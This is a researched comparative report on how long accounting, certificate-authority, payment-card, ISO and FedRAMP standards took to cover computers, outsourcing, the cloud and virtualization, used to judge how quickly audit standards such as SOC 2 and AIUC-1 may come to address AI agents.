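For computers, the table's row on common use refers to audit practice, since an auditor's opinion on financial statements doesn't list the tests.

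| | Computers | Outsourced processing | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ordinary commercial use | 1954 to about 1962 | 1957 to 1961 | 2000 to 2006 |
| First guidance | 1968, in an unofficial book | 1968 in the same book, then an official guide in 1974 | 2011, with SOC 2 |
| Issued standard | 1974 (SAS 3) | 1982 (SAS 44) | 2011 (SOC 2) |
| Effective date | Uncertain for SAS 3; June 2001 for SAS 94 | Uncertain for SAS 44; 1993 for SAS 70 | June 2011 for SSAE 16; SOC 2 was voluntary |
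| Common use | After 1977 | Probably after 2002 | Probably the mid-2010s |
| Lag to issued standard | 12 to 20 years | 21 to 25 years | 5 to 11 years |

The cloud has the shortest lag even if the count starts with Salesforce in 2000. The AICPA could assemble a report for the cloud from parts it already had, whereas it had to develop a new kind of report for outsourcing, so the shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean it had become faster.

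A standard can apply to a new technology without addressing what customers are worried about. SAS 70 already applied to service companies when Salesforce started, so an auditor could have used it to examine a cloud provider from the first day. The AICPA could therefore claim that there was no lag for the cloud, but it took at least five years longer to address customers' concerns. Auditors could likewise have used SOC 2 for AI agents from the start, but that doesn't show that it addresses what those customers are worried about.

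The cloud also followed a sequence that may help predict what happens with agents. Providers used an old report, SAS 70, for a new purpose, the misuse became public, and the AICPA introduced a new report, SOC 2. The causes were less simple than this sequence suggests. Gartner criticized the misuse in 2010, only about a year before SOC 2, but Schellman wrote at the time that articles explaining that SAS 70 was not a security assessment were "a dime a dozen". The misuse had already been public for some time, and Gartner's criticism mostly brought it to a larger audience.

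Computers and outsourcing fit this order less well. In both cases auditors extended methods designed for paper records, but there is little sign that a public scandal over misused reports led to SAS 3 or SAS 44. The Equity Funding fraud is the obvious candidate, but the AICPA's work on computers was well under way before anyone outside the company knew about it.

SOC 2 now seems to have reached the second stage, with accountants publicly complaining about how vendors sell it. A software company that offered its SOC 2 report as proof that its refund agent makes good decisions would be doing what hosting companies did with SAS 70.

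## How web seals, certificate authorities, payment cards and ISO standards adapted

The AICPA took at least 12 years to write a standard for computers and 21 for outsourcing, but others may write standards faster. In the five cases below, either accountants worked with technology companies or another body wrote the rules. The cases also differ in who could punish a company that failed to meet the standard. A web shop could keep trading without its WebTrust seal, but a certificate authority could go bankrupt within weeks of losing browser makers' trust.

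### The WebTrust seal

In September 1997, only two years after Amazon opened its online bookshop, the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart launched WebTrust, a seal that an online shop could display after an accountant had examined the shop.

The AICPA moved quickly partly because accountants wanted new work. One of its committees estimated that assurance for electronic commerce could bring them $2 billion to $11 billion a year, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The upper figure exceeded Forrester Research's $8 billion estimate of all online trade in 1997, though Forrester expected that trade to pass $100 billion by 2000. The AICPA also hoped to pre-empt government regulation, as American Banker's *CPAs Offer To Certify The Security Of Web Sites* reported at the launch.

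*In CPAs We Trust* (Koreto, 1997) describes how the seal worked. A task force chaired by a Deloitte partner wrote the criteria. The accountant checked whether the shop disclosed its business practices, such as delivery times, whether it processed orders correctly, and whether it protected customers' information. The shop then posted the accountant's opinion on its site. Customers who clicked the seal reached a page run by the security company VeriSign, which confirmed that the seal was genuine. The accountant normally examined the site again every 90 days and could ask VeriSign to cancel the seal.

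Westek, which sold presentation equipment, was one of the first companies to apply. It arranged for a secure server and installed an ordering system that could safely take card numbers. Its accountant, Christopher Leach, also had to examine the internet provider that hosted the site, and found the provider cooperative. The only formal training requirement for accountants was a one-day seminar, which Leach thought too little for anyone without a background in internet security.

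WebTrust had a lot in common with today's AIUC-1. Each seal came with roughly quarterly checks and a $100,000 insurance policy, and the AICPA ran the program with a young private company.

### Why few shops bought it

The AICPA originally predicted 400 seals within a year. The list of companies displaying one peaked at 40, including the AICPA itself, and later fell to 16, according to Accounting Today's *WebTrust*. Accounting Today's later article *Remembering WebTrust* says no more than 50 companies ever displayed the seal at once.

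Both articles blame credit cards. Most people paid by card, and the card companies largely guaranteed that a customer who reported a problem would lose no more than $50. The seal therefore offered shoppers protection they mostly had already. In the AICPA's own studies, nearly half of online users said they would be more likely to buy from a site with an accountant's seal, but survey respondents didn't have to act on their answers.

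WebTrust also had cheaper rivals. The privacy seal TRUSTe appeared in June 1997 and BBBOnline in 1999. A shop could typically apply for one by writing a privacy policy and filling in a self-assessment questionnaire. Accounting Today's columnist thought WebTrust's biggest obstacle was that many non-accountants could do the work and consumers did not associate accountants with it.

For *The rise and fall of WebTrust*, Boulianne and Cho (2009) interviewed managers at a large North American telecommunications company, one of the first to get the seal. The company had money to spare, liked to lead in new technology and trusted the accounting profession's endorsement. It dropped the seal after managers began to doubt that the benefits justified the cost and saw other companies leaving. This is only one company, but the same process could explain the fall from 40 seals to 16. Shoppers can't learn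 to look for a seal they rarely see, so every departure made the seal less valuable to the shops that kept it.

The two institutes revised their criteria quickly. They published a draft of new privacy criteria on 15 August 2000 and took comments until 30 September (AICPA/CICA, 2000). The criteria applied to periods beginning after 31 December, less than five months after the draft, whereas the AICPA's 2017 criteria took about 27 months to become compulsory. The AICPA had also split up the programme so that a shop could buy assurance on privacy alone. Neither change brought in many customers, which is a reason to doubt that AIUC-1 will succeed just because AIUC revises it every quarter.

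The comparison with AIUC-1 has limits, because a retailer that rents a refund agent has more reason to care about the certificate than an online shopper did. The retailer pays for the agent's mistakes, while a shopper with a credit card had little to lose from a bad website.

The WebTrust criteria also lasted longer than the seal. In 2003 the AICPA merged them with the criteria for SysTrust, a similar programme for computer systems, to form the Trust Services criteria, according to the timeline in the University of Waterloo's *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (2025). The AICPA had offered the criteria about ten years too early and to the wrong customers. SOC 2 adopted them in 2011, when companies that had moved their data to the cloud were asking for assurance about it.

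### How browser makers made audits compulsory

WebTrust did find a lasting market among certificate authorities, the firms that vouch for a website's identity.

When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a file that ties the bank's domain name to an encryption key. A certificate authority has digitally signed the file. The browser checks the signature against a list of authorities that its maker trusts. If the authority isn't on the list, the browser warns the visitor that the site may be fake. Any authority on the list can normally sign a certificate for any site, so a careless authority can endanger the users of a bank that has never dealt with it.

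VeriSign began selling certificates in 1995. In 2000 the American and Canadian accounting institutes issued WebTrust for Certification Authorities, criteria for auditing firms that issue certificates. By the first half of 2001, accountants were promoting these audits on the grounds that Microsoft required them, according to Accounting Today. Most people then used Microsoft's browser, so certificates from an authority that Microsoft left out were almost worthless. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, adopted a written policy requiring audits in 2005. Browser makers also accepted audits against standards from ETSI, a European standards body.

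The browser makers turned a voluntary report into a condition of doing business without the backing of any law, and they could enforce it by changing their list of trusted certificate authorities. But each authority still chose and paid its auditor, which left room for the conflict of interest that worries sceptics today.

### The DigiNotar breach

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for ordinary websites and for the Dutch government's online services. De Bruijn's *Independent Auditors' Report* (2008), signed for the accounting firm PwC, examined DigiNotar against the WebTrust criteria for "extended validation" certificates, which require stricter identity checks. PwC qualified its opinion because DigiNotar had left one field, the customer's business category, out of its certificates. In November 2010, PwC certified that DigiNotar's management system complied with two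 ETSI standards (PwC, 2010). The certificate was valid for three years, subject to yearly surveillance audits.

Less than eight months later, an intruder broke in. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government:

- 17 June 2011: the intruder breaks into DigiNotar's web servers.
- 1 July: the intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the servers for issuing certificates.
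- 10 July: the intruder issues the first false certificate.
- 19 July: DigiNotar staff get a broken automated test working again. It shows that some certificates don't match the office records, and they revoke the false ones they can find.
- 28 August: a Gmail user in Iran asks on a Google forum why the Chrome browser is warning about a certificate.
- 3 September: the Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that haven't already done so follow.
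- 20 September: a court declares DigiNotar bankrupt.

DigiNotar had missed a false certificate for google.com in July. An attacker used it to impersonate Google to users at about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, and may have read their email and collected their passwords. The Gmail user saw a warning only because Google had built an extra check for its own certificates into Chrome.

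Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificates. They identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar generally kept on the same servers.

It is unclear how much blame the auditors deserve. A commentator in the Dutch trade magazine Computable (2011) argued that DigiNotar's weaknesses, including outdated software, missing antivirus protection and the lack of secure central logging, all breached one of the ETSI standards, and that the yearly audit should have found them. The commentator declined to accuse the auditor, PwC, because DigiNotar was responsible for meeting the standard. Some of the weaknesses may also have appeared after the audit. But an auditor can check for antivirus software in minutes, and servers rarely fall far behind on updates in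 a few months, so the auditors probably missed some of the weaknesses or did not check for them.

The Dutch accreditation council oversaw the bodies that issued these certificates, including PwC's certification company. Even so, *DigiNotar* (Van der Meulen, 2013) lists lack of oversight among the weaknesses that turned the breach into a disaster. AIUC has no outside overseer, and DigiNotar's case suggests that appointing one would not be enough by itself.

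Browser makers punished DigiNotar quickly once the facts were public. Its owner, VASCO, had claimed that the breach would have little material effect on the business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, but DigiNotar was bankrupt 23 days after the forum post. The Dutch telecoms regulator, which registered DigiNotar for legally binding signatures, ended that registration only on 14 September, after most browser makers had acted.

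Removal also hurts an authority's customers, who have to replace their certificates before visitors start seeing warnings. Microsoft delayed the update removing trust by a week in the Netherlands, at the Dutch government's request. Removing a larger authority affects more customers. When Google and Mozilla lost confidence in the much larger Symantec in 2017, they withdrew trust in stages over about a year.

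### The baseline requirements

The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, adopted its Baseline Requirements in late 2011. The requirements took effect in July 2012 and set minimum rules for every publicly trusted website certificate, such as how to confirm that an applicant controls a domain. The group's earlier guidelines had covered only extended validation certificates.

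The forum had published a draft in April 2011, three months before the DigiNotar intruder issued the first false certificate. As with Equity Funding and SAS 3, the scandal may have hurried the drafters without starting their work. It probably had more influence on the forum's separate network security rules, which took effect in January 2013 and covered software updates and logs, among other things. Accountants then turned the forum's rules into new WebTrust audit criteria.

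The forum can't fine anybody or withdraw a certificate. Its rules bind authorities because browser makers demand compliance from every authority on their lists.

Browser makers can also reject an auditor. In 2016 Mozilla stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office after serious failures at WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority that the office had audited. Browser makers thus do part of the job that sceptics want a public board to do. They have the staff to judge audits, and their own users suffer if an audit is wrong. An auditor that loses Mozilla's confidence will soon lose this business, even if its clients are satisfied.

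### Payment cards

By the time Accounting Today looked back on WebTrust, the AICPA's own website displayed a rival seal from the security company TrustWave. The seal indicated compliance with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to companies that store, process or transmit card data.

In December 2004, about ten years after shops began taking cards online, the major card companies published PCI DSS to replace their separate security programmes. In 2006 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) to maintain it.

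The $50 limit that made shoppers indifferent to WebTrust helps to explain why PCI DSS succeeded. When shoppers don't pay for the fraudulent use of stolen card numbers, banks and shops have to, so the card companies had a strong reason to make shops more careful. They also had the means, because a shop can accept cards only through a bank. A card company can fine the bank, which passes the fine on to the shop under their contract. In serious cases the shop can lose the right to take cards. The council writes the standard and approves the assessors but leaves punishment to the card companies and banks. Large merchants generally have a formal assessment, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire. Some companies that passed their assessments later lost card data.

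PCI DSS is much more specific than the Trust Services Criteria, which makes it easier to test but also easier for new technology to disrupt. For example, PCI DSS allowed only one primary function per server, to stop a break-in at a shop's website from exposing the card database on the same machine. But from 2001, companies could buy VMware server products that let one physical server run several virtual machines, which are software that behaves like separate computers. PCI DSS did not explain whether the website and the database could run as two virtual machines on one physical server, so a shop could pass with one assessor and fail with another.

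In October 2010, version 2.0 of PCI DSS applied the rule to each virtual machine. This settled whether companies' virtualized systems were allowed, nine years after VMware's first server products and six years after the first version of PCI DSS. A group of the council's member companies and assessors published longer guidance in June 2011.

The PCI Security Standards Council released version 4.0 of its card security standard in March 2022, after consulting on drafts since 2019. Of its 64 new requirements, 51 were only recommended practice until 31 March 2025. One of those 51 requires shops to keep a list of the scripts on their payment pages and authorize each one. It guards against criminals who alter a checkout page's code to copy card numbers as customers type them, as happened to British Airways in 2018. The requirement became mandatory about six and a half years after that theft.

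In January 2025, two months before the deadline, the council revised the questionnaire for merchants that leave card processing entirely to other companies. It removed the script requirements and instead had those merchants confirm that their sites were not open to script-based attacks. PCI SSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the January changes as a response to stakeholder feedback. A standards body can therefore still weaken a published standard shortly before it takes effect, even when the date is fixed.

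### The PCI council's guidance on AI

The council has been much faster to give advice on AI. Its first AI guidance, on assessors' own use of AI, came out on 17 March 2025, according to Wolf & Company's *What the PCI Security Standards Council's AI Guidance Means for Assessors*. PCI SSC's *AI Principles*, from September 2025, covers AI systems in payments, including agents. On 8 October 2026 the council announced a longer document, *Security Considerations for AI Systems*.

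The principles cover several of the refund agent's main controls, including some that the AICPA's seven draft topics leave out. The agent should have its own credentials, which the shop can track and revoke. The shop should log what the agent does, hold a named person responsible, and be able to switch the agent off easily. When planning for security incidents, the shop should also treat the agent as a possible "malicious insider".

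*PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises the newer document, in which the council recommends that no single AI system combine access to sensitive data, communication with outsiders and unrestricted input from untrusted sources. The refund agent probably does all three, because it reads messages from strangers, looks up their orders and writes back to them, so the shop would have to redesign it to follow this advice. Where a job needs all three, the council suggests dividing it among agents with different permissions. The shop could have one agent read the complaint and pass on only the order number and the type of damage. A second agent could then decide on the refund without seeing the customer's message, which would make it harder for a fraudster to manipulate.

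The council accepts that a company may let an agent work under monitoring, without human approval of every action, if the company has defined what the agent may do, what should trigger a shutdown and how staff can reverse a mistake. But if an agent has access to unencrypted card data, the council calls for explicit human approval of any action that involves the data. The shop could avoid the need for approval by giving its agent a payment token, a substitute for the card number, as the council's principles also recommend.

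The council's press release, reproduced in IT Business Net's *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (2026), says this guidance is not mandatory and that the standards take precedence where the two differ. The only "must" in the principles is that AI systems meet the PCI requirements that already apply. Those requirements come from PCI DSS version 4.0.1 of June 2024. The payment software developer Revilla points out in *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era* that this version has nothing specific about agents. If the refund agent handles card data, the shop has to restrict the agent's access and log its activity, but the shop can ignore the advice to split the agent in two and still pass.

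The people who would have to follow a binding rule already help with the drafting. The council developed the October document with a group of senior assessors and its Board of Advisors, which has 64 member organizations. Guidance is also the council's usual response to new technology. In 2025 it published eight guidance documents, two of them on AI, and two standards.

The council's first guidance on agents took 30 months if measured from March 2023, or 11 months if measured from October 2024. Both are far shorter than the nine years for virtual machines, but they measure the time to guidance, not to a requirement. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that standards become useful once somebody turns broad objectives into technical requirements, common tests and evidence. The council hasn't yet done that for agents.

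### ISO/IEC 27001 and the cloud

ISO/IEC 27001 grew out of a British standard of the 1990s and became international in 2005. Experts nominated by national standards bodies draft it, and those bodies vote on the result. To get a certificate, a company assesses its own risks, chooses controls, compares them with the standard's reference list and explains why it left out any controls on that list.

The standard already required a company that moved its customer records to Amazon's servers in 2007 to assess the risk of doing so. In this sense it covered the cloud from the start, much as SAS 70 did. But its reference list of controls didn't name cloud services, so a certifier had no cloud-specific control to ask about.

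The 2013 revision cut the list from 133 controls to 114 and added a section on suppliers. It still contained no control for cloud services, although the companion guidance mentioned them briefly. The same committee then issued two codes of practice for cloud services. ISO/IEC 27018 (2014) covers personal data that a cloud provider handles for its customers. ISO/IEC 27017 (2015) covers cloud security more generally and gives separate advice to providers and customers, for instance on who is responsible for what and how to keep one customer's virtual machines apart from another's.

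Both codes are advisory, but cloud providers paid certifiers to check their controls against them, and Microsoft announced in February 2015 that it was the first major provider to adopt ISO/IEC 27018. Customers could also make a code binding on a provider by writing it into their contract. So a voluntary code can gain some force if enough large buyers ask for it, but a small customer with a standard contract had to accept what the provider offered.

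A cloud control entered the certifiable standard in October 2022. It covered choosing, using and leaving cloud services, and was one of 11 new controls in a list of 93. Certified companies had until 31 October 2025 to move to the new version, so a company could hold a valid certificate without addressing that control until 19 years after Amazon began renting out servers. Most certified companies had probably dealt with the subject earlier, through the supplier controls or the two codes.

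A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and an accreditation body can discipline the certifier. A company that loses its certificate can still trade, but it may lose contracts that require one.

For AI, ISO didn't wait for the next revision of its security standard, but published ISO/IEC 42001 separately.

### FedRAMP

US federal agencies that bought cloud services used to assess providers separately, so a provider with ten agency customers might go through ten reviews. In December 2011 the White House budget office ordered agencies to use a shared programme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Like the accountants' "third-party review" of 1974, it lets many customers rely on one examination.

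FedRAMP began operating in June 2012, and agencies had until June 2014 to make the services they already used meet its requirements. Officials from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration set those requirements. They chose most of the controls from a catalogue NIST had written for the government's own systems, so they had relatively little to draft.

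A provider pays an accredited outside assessor to test its controls. A government official then reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. SOC 2 lacks this last step, since each customer reads the report alone or doesn't read it. An authorized provider also has to keep sending the government security data, such as monthly scan results, and can lose its authorization.

The order applied to agencies, so it affected providers only if they wanted federal customers. In December 2019, the GAO reported that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed had not always used FedRAMP to authorize cloud services, and that one of them was using 90 services without a FedRAMP authorization. A mandate to buy only audited services is weak if buyers aren't punished for ignoring it. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022.

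Borrowing NIST's catalogue saved FedRAMP time at the start but delayed a later update. NIST published a major revision in September 2020, and FedRAMP didn't issue matching requirements until May 2023. Anyone who builds a standard for agents on another body's text may face a similar delay at each revision.

### The five dates for each case

For payment cards, the table uses virtual machines as the new technology, because PCI DSS did not exist when shops began taking cards online. The dates of common use are estimates, except the one for WebTrust.

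| | Web shops (WebTrust) | Certificate authorities | Virtual machines (PCI DSS) | Cloud (ISO/IEC 27001) | Cloud (FedRAMP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ordinary commercial use | 1994 to 1995 | 1995 | 2001 | 2000 to 2006 | 2000 to 2006 |
| First guidance | 1997, with the seal | 2000, with the audit criteria | 2010, in version 2.0 | 2013 to 2014 | 2010, in a proposal |
| Issued standard | 1997 | 2000; Baseline Requirements in 2011 | October 2010 | October 2022 | December 2011 |
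| Effective date | Voluntary | About 2001, through Microsoft; Baseline Requirements in July 2012 | January 2011, with a year's overlap | October 2025 | June 2012, or June 2014 for services in use |
| Common use | Never | Mid-2000s | From about 2012 | From about 2024 | Late 2010s |
| Lag to issued standard | 2 to 3 years | 5 years | 9 years | 16 to 22 years | 5 to 11 years |

WebTrust has the shortest lag in the table and was the least used. The long lag for ISO/IEC 27001 overstates how far it fell behind, because certifiers were checking cloud providers against the two codes by 2015. Measuring to ISO/IEC 27018 instead shortens the lag to between 8 and 14 years, but that code only gave advice. Companies that relied on the advice waited another eight years for a control in the certifiable standard, and up to three more before they had to use the new version.

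## Why some revisions took two years and others ten

Standard-setters took between 2 and 25 years to issue a text in the eight cases below. Lags are in calendar years. Where the start date is disputed, the shorter lag runs from the latest plausible date and the longer one from the earliest.

| Case | Start | To first guidance | To issued standard | To compulsory use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shops (WebTrust) | 1994 to 1995 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | Voluntary |
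| Certificate authorities (WebTrust criteria) | 1995 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Cloud (SOC 2) | 2000 to 2006 | 5 to 11 | 5 to 11 | Voluntary |
| Cloud (FedRAMP) | 2000 to 2006 | 4 to 10 | 5 to 11 | 6 to 12 |
| Virtual machines (PCI DSS) | 2001 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Computers (SAS 3) | 1954 to 1962 | 6 to 14 | 12 to 20 | Uncertain |
| Cloud (ISO/IEC 27001) | 2000 to 2006 | 7 to 13 | 16 to 22 | 19 to 25 |
| Outsourcing (SAS 44) | 1957 to 1961 | 7 to 11 | 21 to 25 | Uncertain |
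| **Median, latest start** | | 5.5 | 7 | 8.5 (four cases) |
| **Median, earliest start** | | 10.5 | 11 | 11.5 (four cases) |

The median lag to an issued standard is therefore 7 or 11 years, depending on the start date chosen for the cloud, which three of the eight cases share. Moving that date from 2000 to 2006 lowers the median from 11 to 7 even if every other start date stays the same, while moving only the others leaves it at 11. The start date for computers matters less. ISACA places the wider use of mainframes in the 1960s, and a start date of 1965 would cut the lag for SAS 3 to nine years, but it would lower the higher median only from 11 to 10 and leave the other at 7.

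The last column covers only half the cases, so its medians aren't comparable with those in the other columns. For those four cases, the median lag to an issued standard is 7 or 10 years, so compulsory use followed about a year and a half later.

Eight cases are too few for fine distinctions, and the three cloud cases are hardly independent of each other. The lags also look too short because the table includes only cases in which somebody eventually issued a standard. The AICPA (2026) says accountants increasingly get requests for assurance on digital assets, among other subjects, but the new subject sections in its attestation proposal cover only sustainability. Adding two technologies that had gone 15 years without a standard to the table would raise the medians to 10.5 and 13.

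### The four waits

A lag consists of four waits: for someone to propose a change, for drafting and comment, for the effective date, and for the first reports. Five of the cases have enough dates to roughly estimate the length of each wait. The first wait ends when the responsible body takes its first known step, such as appointing a committee. The fourth ends when reports come into common use, because nobody recorded the date of the first one.

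| Case | Proposal | Drafting and comment | Effective date | Common use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 4 to 12 years | 8 years | Uncertain | More than 3 years after issue |
| Outsourcing | 9 to 13 years | 12 years | Uncertain | About 20 years after issue |
| Virtual machines | About 7 years | Up to 2 years | 1 year | Almost at once |
| Cloud (ISO/IEC 27001) | 12 to 18 years | About 4 years | 3 years | Before the deadline |
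| Cloud (FedRAMP) | 4 to 10 years | 1 year | 6 months | 5 years or more |

Two of the drafting times are estimates. The PCI council published the previous version of its standard in October 2008, so it probably spent no more than two years on the virtual machine rule. The estimate for ISO's 2022 revision is based on how long a large ISO project usually takes.

In the three newer cases, the wait for a proposal was longer than drafting and the delay before the effective date combined. For computers and outsourcing, drafting took about as long as the first wait, but the AICPA worked on a standard for only part of that time and also published a book and a guide. The fourth wait may have been the longest for outsourcing, though its end date is little better than a guess.

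The first wait was long partly because standard-setters revise most texts on a cycle, so a technology left out of one revision can't be added until the next. The 2013 revision of ISO/IEC 27001 left out the cloud, and the wait for the next revision was nine years, far longer than it would have taken to draft one control.

The Trust Services Criteria had a similar delay. COSO revised its framework of internal control in 2013, but the AICPA did not propose aligning its criteria with the framework's 17 principles until September 2016. According to IAS Plus, the final version appeared in a guide in January 2017. Companies could then use the old criteria for another 23 months. COSO's change took more than five years to become compulsory under the criteria, and the AICPA spent about four months of that on public comment and final drafting.

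Standards can be just as slow to drop old technology. The accounting firm Sikich described an earlier draft of the SOC 2 criteria that removed the e-commerce criteria. These were probably left over from WebTrust, whose seal shops had stopped using years before.

The AI topics in the AICPA's October 2026 draft may have been proposed sooner because a general overhaul was already due. Umesh reported that Amy Pawlicki justified the draft by how much companies' handling of information and risk had changed "over the past decade", which sounds like a routine update ten years after the last one. The draft appeared 24 months after Salesforce put Agentforce on sale, or 43 months after AutoGPT's release. That would end the first wait for agents, unless the wait is counted until a proposal mentions them by name.

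The last wait depends on practical instructions as well as rules. In 1974, SAS 3 required auditors to evaluate computer controls, but two years later the AICPA (1976) was still drafting the guide meant to help them do it. The draft described control techniques, outlined typical tests and discussed how a weak control should affect the rest of the audit. Until the final guide came out in 1977, auditors had to evaluate these controls without an official manual.

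### How each body drafts a text

The AICPA has a fairly short procedure for revising the Trust Services Criteria. A working group of practitioners writes a draft, the AICPA publishes it for comment, the group revises it, and a senior committee approves the result. The current comment period is 79 days.

Auditing and attestation standards go through a different body, the Auditing Standards Board. Its 2026 attestation project shows the steps:

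1. Other AICPA committees and task forces send the board a list of topics that cause trouble in practice.
2. The board prepares a draft and votes to publish it. The AICPA announced this vote on 5 February 2026.
3. The AICPA publishes the main draft (26 February) and a second draft that adjusts related sections to match (25 March).
4. The public comments for at least 120 days. The period ended on 30 June.
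5. The board discusses the comment letters, which it began to do in August.
6. The board revises the text and votes on a final version, probably in 2027.
7. The standard takes effect, on the proposed date of 15 June 2029.

ISO has more votes, starting with a 12-week vote by national standards bodies on whether to begin a project. Experts then write a working draft and usually circulate it within their committee. A full draft goes to the national bodies for another 12-week vote, and it passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the experts then make technical changes, the national bodies hold a final eight-week vote. The three votes add up to only about seven months. An ISO project normally has a limit of 18 to 36 months, and most of its time is spent writing and answering comments.

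The PCI council consults its member organizations and assessors rather than the general public. It held comment rounds on version 4.0 of its card security standard in late 2019 and late 2020, and published the final text in March 2022.

| Text | First public or member draft to final text | Final text to compulsory use |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Services Criteria, 2017 | 4 months | 23 months |
| AICPA attestation standards, 2026 proposal | 10 to 22 months, if adopted in 2027 | 18 to 29 months |
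| ISO/IEC 27001, 2022 | Within a project of roughly 3 to 4 years | 36 months |
| PCI DSS 4.0 | About 29 months | 36 months for the later requirements |

In each of these examples, users get at least about as long to prepare for the new text as the drafters spent consulting on it. This wait is also the easiest to shorten, because the standard-setter chooses the effective date. The AICPA issued SAS 94 in April 2001 for periods beginning less than two months later, but it gave accountants 14 months to prepare for SSAE 16. A short transition is harder to meet, however, because accounting firms have to rewrite their methods and retrain staff, and a company may need a year of records before an auditor can test a new control for a Type 2 report.

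### The 2026 attestation proposal

The attestation standards, the upper layer of SOC 2, are slow to change partly because so many kinds of engagement depend on them. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) describes a structure of building blocks. The first applies to every engagement, the second depends on the level of assurance, and the third adds rules for particular subjects. An accountant who examines a company's sustainability figures would use all three. SOC 2 uses only the first two because it has no subject block of its own.

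A change to the foundation therefore affects engagements unrelated to the reason for the change. The board wanted to address sustainability and other new subjects, and ended up proposing adjustments to six other sections, including the one for SOC 1 reports. An accountant may adopt the new rules early, but must adopt the revised foundation together with everything that depends on it.

The attestation changes would take almost 40 months from first draft to proposed effective date, compared with 14 for the 2026 draft of the SOC 2 criteria. If both keep to their timetables, auditors will have to use the new AI points of focus for about a year and a half before they must follow the new rules on evidence. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) explains that the attestation draft would add guidance on whether information is relevant and reliable enough to count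 as evidence, and would have accountants consider suspected fraud. Bright Defense sells help with SOC 2, but warns companies against preparing for rules that may still change.

Accountants have sold assurance on sustainability reports without waiting for the standard. The AICPA last updated its guide to these engagements in December 2022, and the international standard followed in November 2024, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Among S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information for 2023, 73% had obtained outside assurance on at least some of it. The service was thus in common use years before the American standard, whereas for computers the standard came first. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants filled gaps by borrowing from the auditing standards, which is "not ideal" because it can lead them to treat similar cases differently.

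The upper layer isn't always this slow. A narrower amendment, drafted in 2025, would let accountants issue a qualified conclusion when a client limits the scope of a review, a lighter engagement than an examination. The Journal of Accountancy gives its proposed effective date as 15 December 2026, less than two years after the draft. The size of the change seems to matter at least as much as the layer. The board also has other work, including a standard on auditors' responsibilities for fraud, which Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* lists as another priority for 2026.

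The volume of comments can't explain the delay either. The board received 23 responses, according to the AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026). Bright Defense's partial list of respondents contains accounting firms, government auditors and professional bodies, but no technology company. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB member, thinks the AICPA should hear more from technology companies, according to Cohn's *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (2026). Consulting them might improve the rules for AI but probably wouldn't get them finished sooner.

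### Scandals, laws, large buyers and rivals

Revisions to standards were usually under way or finished before the scandals often credited with forcing them. The AICPA had been working on computer auditing for seven years when the Equity Funding fraud came out. The CA/Browser Forum published its draft Baseline Requirements before the attack on DigiNotar, and the AICPA issued SSAE 16 before Gartner criticized the misuse of SAS 70. WebTrust, the fastest case, followed no scandal.

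Even the parts of the Equity Funding report that pointed towards change had little to do with computers. The AICPA's special committee judged auditing standards favourably except on two subjects, the confirmation of insurance policies and transactions between related parties. It offered no conclusions on related-party transactions because another AICPA committee was already studying them. That committee's standard came out later in 1975.

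Scandals seem to speed up revisions most when drafters can respond by adding a paragraph or a short set of rules to an existing text. The AICPA's 2022 point of focus on data recovery came about two years after the rise in ransomware, and the forum's network security rules took effect 16 months after DigiNotar went bankrupt. But the theft of card numbers from British Airways' checkout page in 2018 didn't lead to a compulsory rule for six and a half years.

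Laws don't reliably speed up drafting. FedRAMP had the US government's authority, yet it took as long as the voluntary SOC 2, whichever start date one uses. The European Union gave its standards bodies a deadline for AI standards, and the first standard took effect 18 months after that deadline. Drafters can miss a legal deadline if the only consequence is that they get a new one.

A law can do much more to shorten the fourth wait. SAS 70 reports had existed for a decade before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave managers of listed companies a reason to ask for them. The threat of a law may also prompt drafters to start. The AICPA launched WebTrust partly to pre-empt regulation, and the Journal of Accountancy cites recent federal and state regulatory action as one source of demand behind the 2026 attestation proposal.

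Large buyers have a similar effect to laws. Microsoft made the certificate authority audits close to compulsory about a year after the accounting institutes issued the criteria. However, the card companies had as much power over shops as Microsoft had over certificate authorities, and they still took nine years to settle the question of virtual machines. Buyers of cloud services were asking for ISO/IEC 27018 by 2015, but ISO/IEC 27001 didn't include a cloud control until 2022. WebTrust also counts against this explanation, because the AICPA drafted it quickly for shoppers who turned out not to want it.

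Rivalry is the hardest explanation to judge. AIUC had been selling its certification for 15 months when the AICPA published its draft criteria, and the AICPA may have wanted to protect SOC 2. But Bramwell reported a partnership between the two organisations nine days before the AICPA announced the draft. Work on rewriting the whole set of criteria must have begun long before then, and the AICPA seems to regard AIUC as a partner at least as much as a competitor. Among the older cases, TRUSTe launched only three months before WebTrust, too late to have prompted the work on it. ISO/IEC 27001 is the clearest counterexample because it competed with SOC 2 for cloud customers from 2011 and still took another 11 years to add its control. FedRAMP had no real rival and was much quicker.

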